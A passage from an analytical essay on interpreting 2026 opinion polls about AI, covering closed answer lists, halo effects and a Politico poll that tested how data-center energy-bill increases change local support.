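A closed list also leaves out whatever its author didn't think of. Bloomberg reported that electricity costs, water use and noise were the "main reasons" people gave for opposing data centers, but those three were the only choices on the list. Gallup's results on the same subject, summarized by RealClearPolling, include people whose main concern was AI itself, which the three-item list didn't offer as an answer.

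The last and most serious problem is that people may give a reason because they already dislike AI, rather than dislike AI for that reason. In *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, her story on the Fox News poll, Balara (2026) wrote that viewing AI as harmful "leads to an overall negative opinion" of it. The poll can't show that, because a voter who already dislikes AI, for whatever reason, will probably say it hurts privacy, jobs and the economy when an interviewer asks about each one. Psychologists call this a halo effect.

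Some of the answers seem to reflect a general wariness of AI. Democrats and independents told Fox News by double-digit margins that AI hurts more than it helps in every area, including US competitiveness, where voters as a whole thought it helped. In a March survey of 2,500 adults, CBS News found that people who wouldn't want AI handling their finances or driving their taxi were also more likely to oppose the military using it to analyze data. A fear of robot taxis seems unlikely to cause opposition to military data analysis, but a general wariness of AI could easily cause both.

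The same survey found that people who expected AI to reduce jobs were more likely to want the government to restrict it. Fear of job losses could make people want restrictions, or a general dislike of AI could lead people both to expect job losses and to want restrictions.

Layoffs and data center fights both increased after March. If they were powerful causes of dislike, we'd expect more people to see AI as harmful by the fall. In the two Quinnipiac University polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life was 55% in March and 53% in September. Something else may have offset their effect, such as people finding AI more useful, but the result is weak evidence against either cause having a large and immediate effect.

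### A poll that changed the price

A better method is to change the suspected cause and see whether people's answers change, because it doesn't require them to know their own reasons. The experiments with frightening articles about AI used this method to test warnings of catastrophe. The closest equivalent for electricity bills is a Politico poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*.

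The pollsters first asked about a new data center in the respondent's area, which 37% supported and 28% opposed. Support was 23% if the data center would raise the respondent's energy bill by $5 a month, and 12% if the increase would be $50 a month.

The $5 increase reduced support by 14 points, or more than a third of the supporters. Adding another $45 reduced it by only 11 more. If people were only weighing the cost, the additional $45 would probably have reduced support much more than the first $5 did. Perhaps many of the original supporters had never considered their bills, and mentioning them was enough to change their minds. Or they may have objected on principle to paying anything for a technology company's building. A real increase can fall within the range Politico tested, such as the rough estimate of $22 a month for a household in PJM's territory.

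This is decent evidence that higher bills would turn people against data centers. It is stronger evidence than the 72% of opponents who said yes to "electricity costs," because some of them would presumably oppose even a data center that cut their bills. It is a full experiment only if each person saw just one version, chosen at random. Someone who hears all three prices in a row can guess the pollster's point and may feel pushed to express less support each time.

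The same poll shows why asking directly can mislead. Twenty-nine percent picked higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses. Two of these three answers are about electricity, which may have helped electricity rank above jobs. In Climate Power's March survey, jobs were a bigger worry than electricity.

Politico's question was about support for a building, so it can't show that higher bills make people dislike AI. A pollster could test that by telling a random half of the sample that AI will add $5 a month to their bill, then asking everyone NBC's question about their feelings toward AI. Other groups could hear about layoffs, target selection in Iran or an AI company's broken promise. Comparing the groups' answers would show how much each piece of news can lower AI's rating, but not how many voters had such news in mind when NBC called in March.
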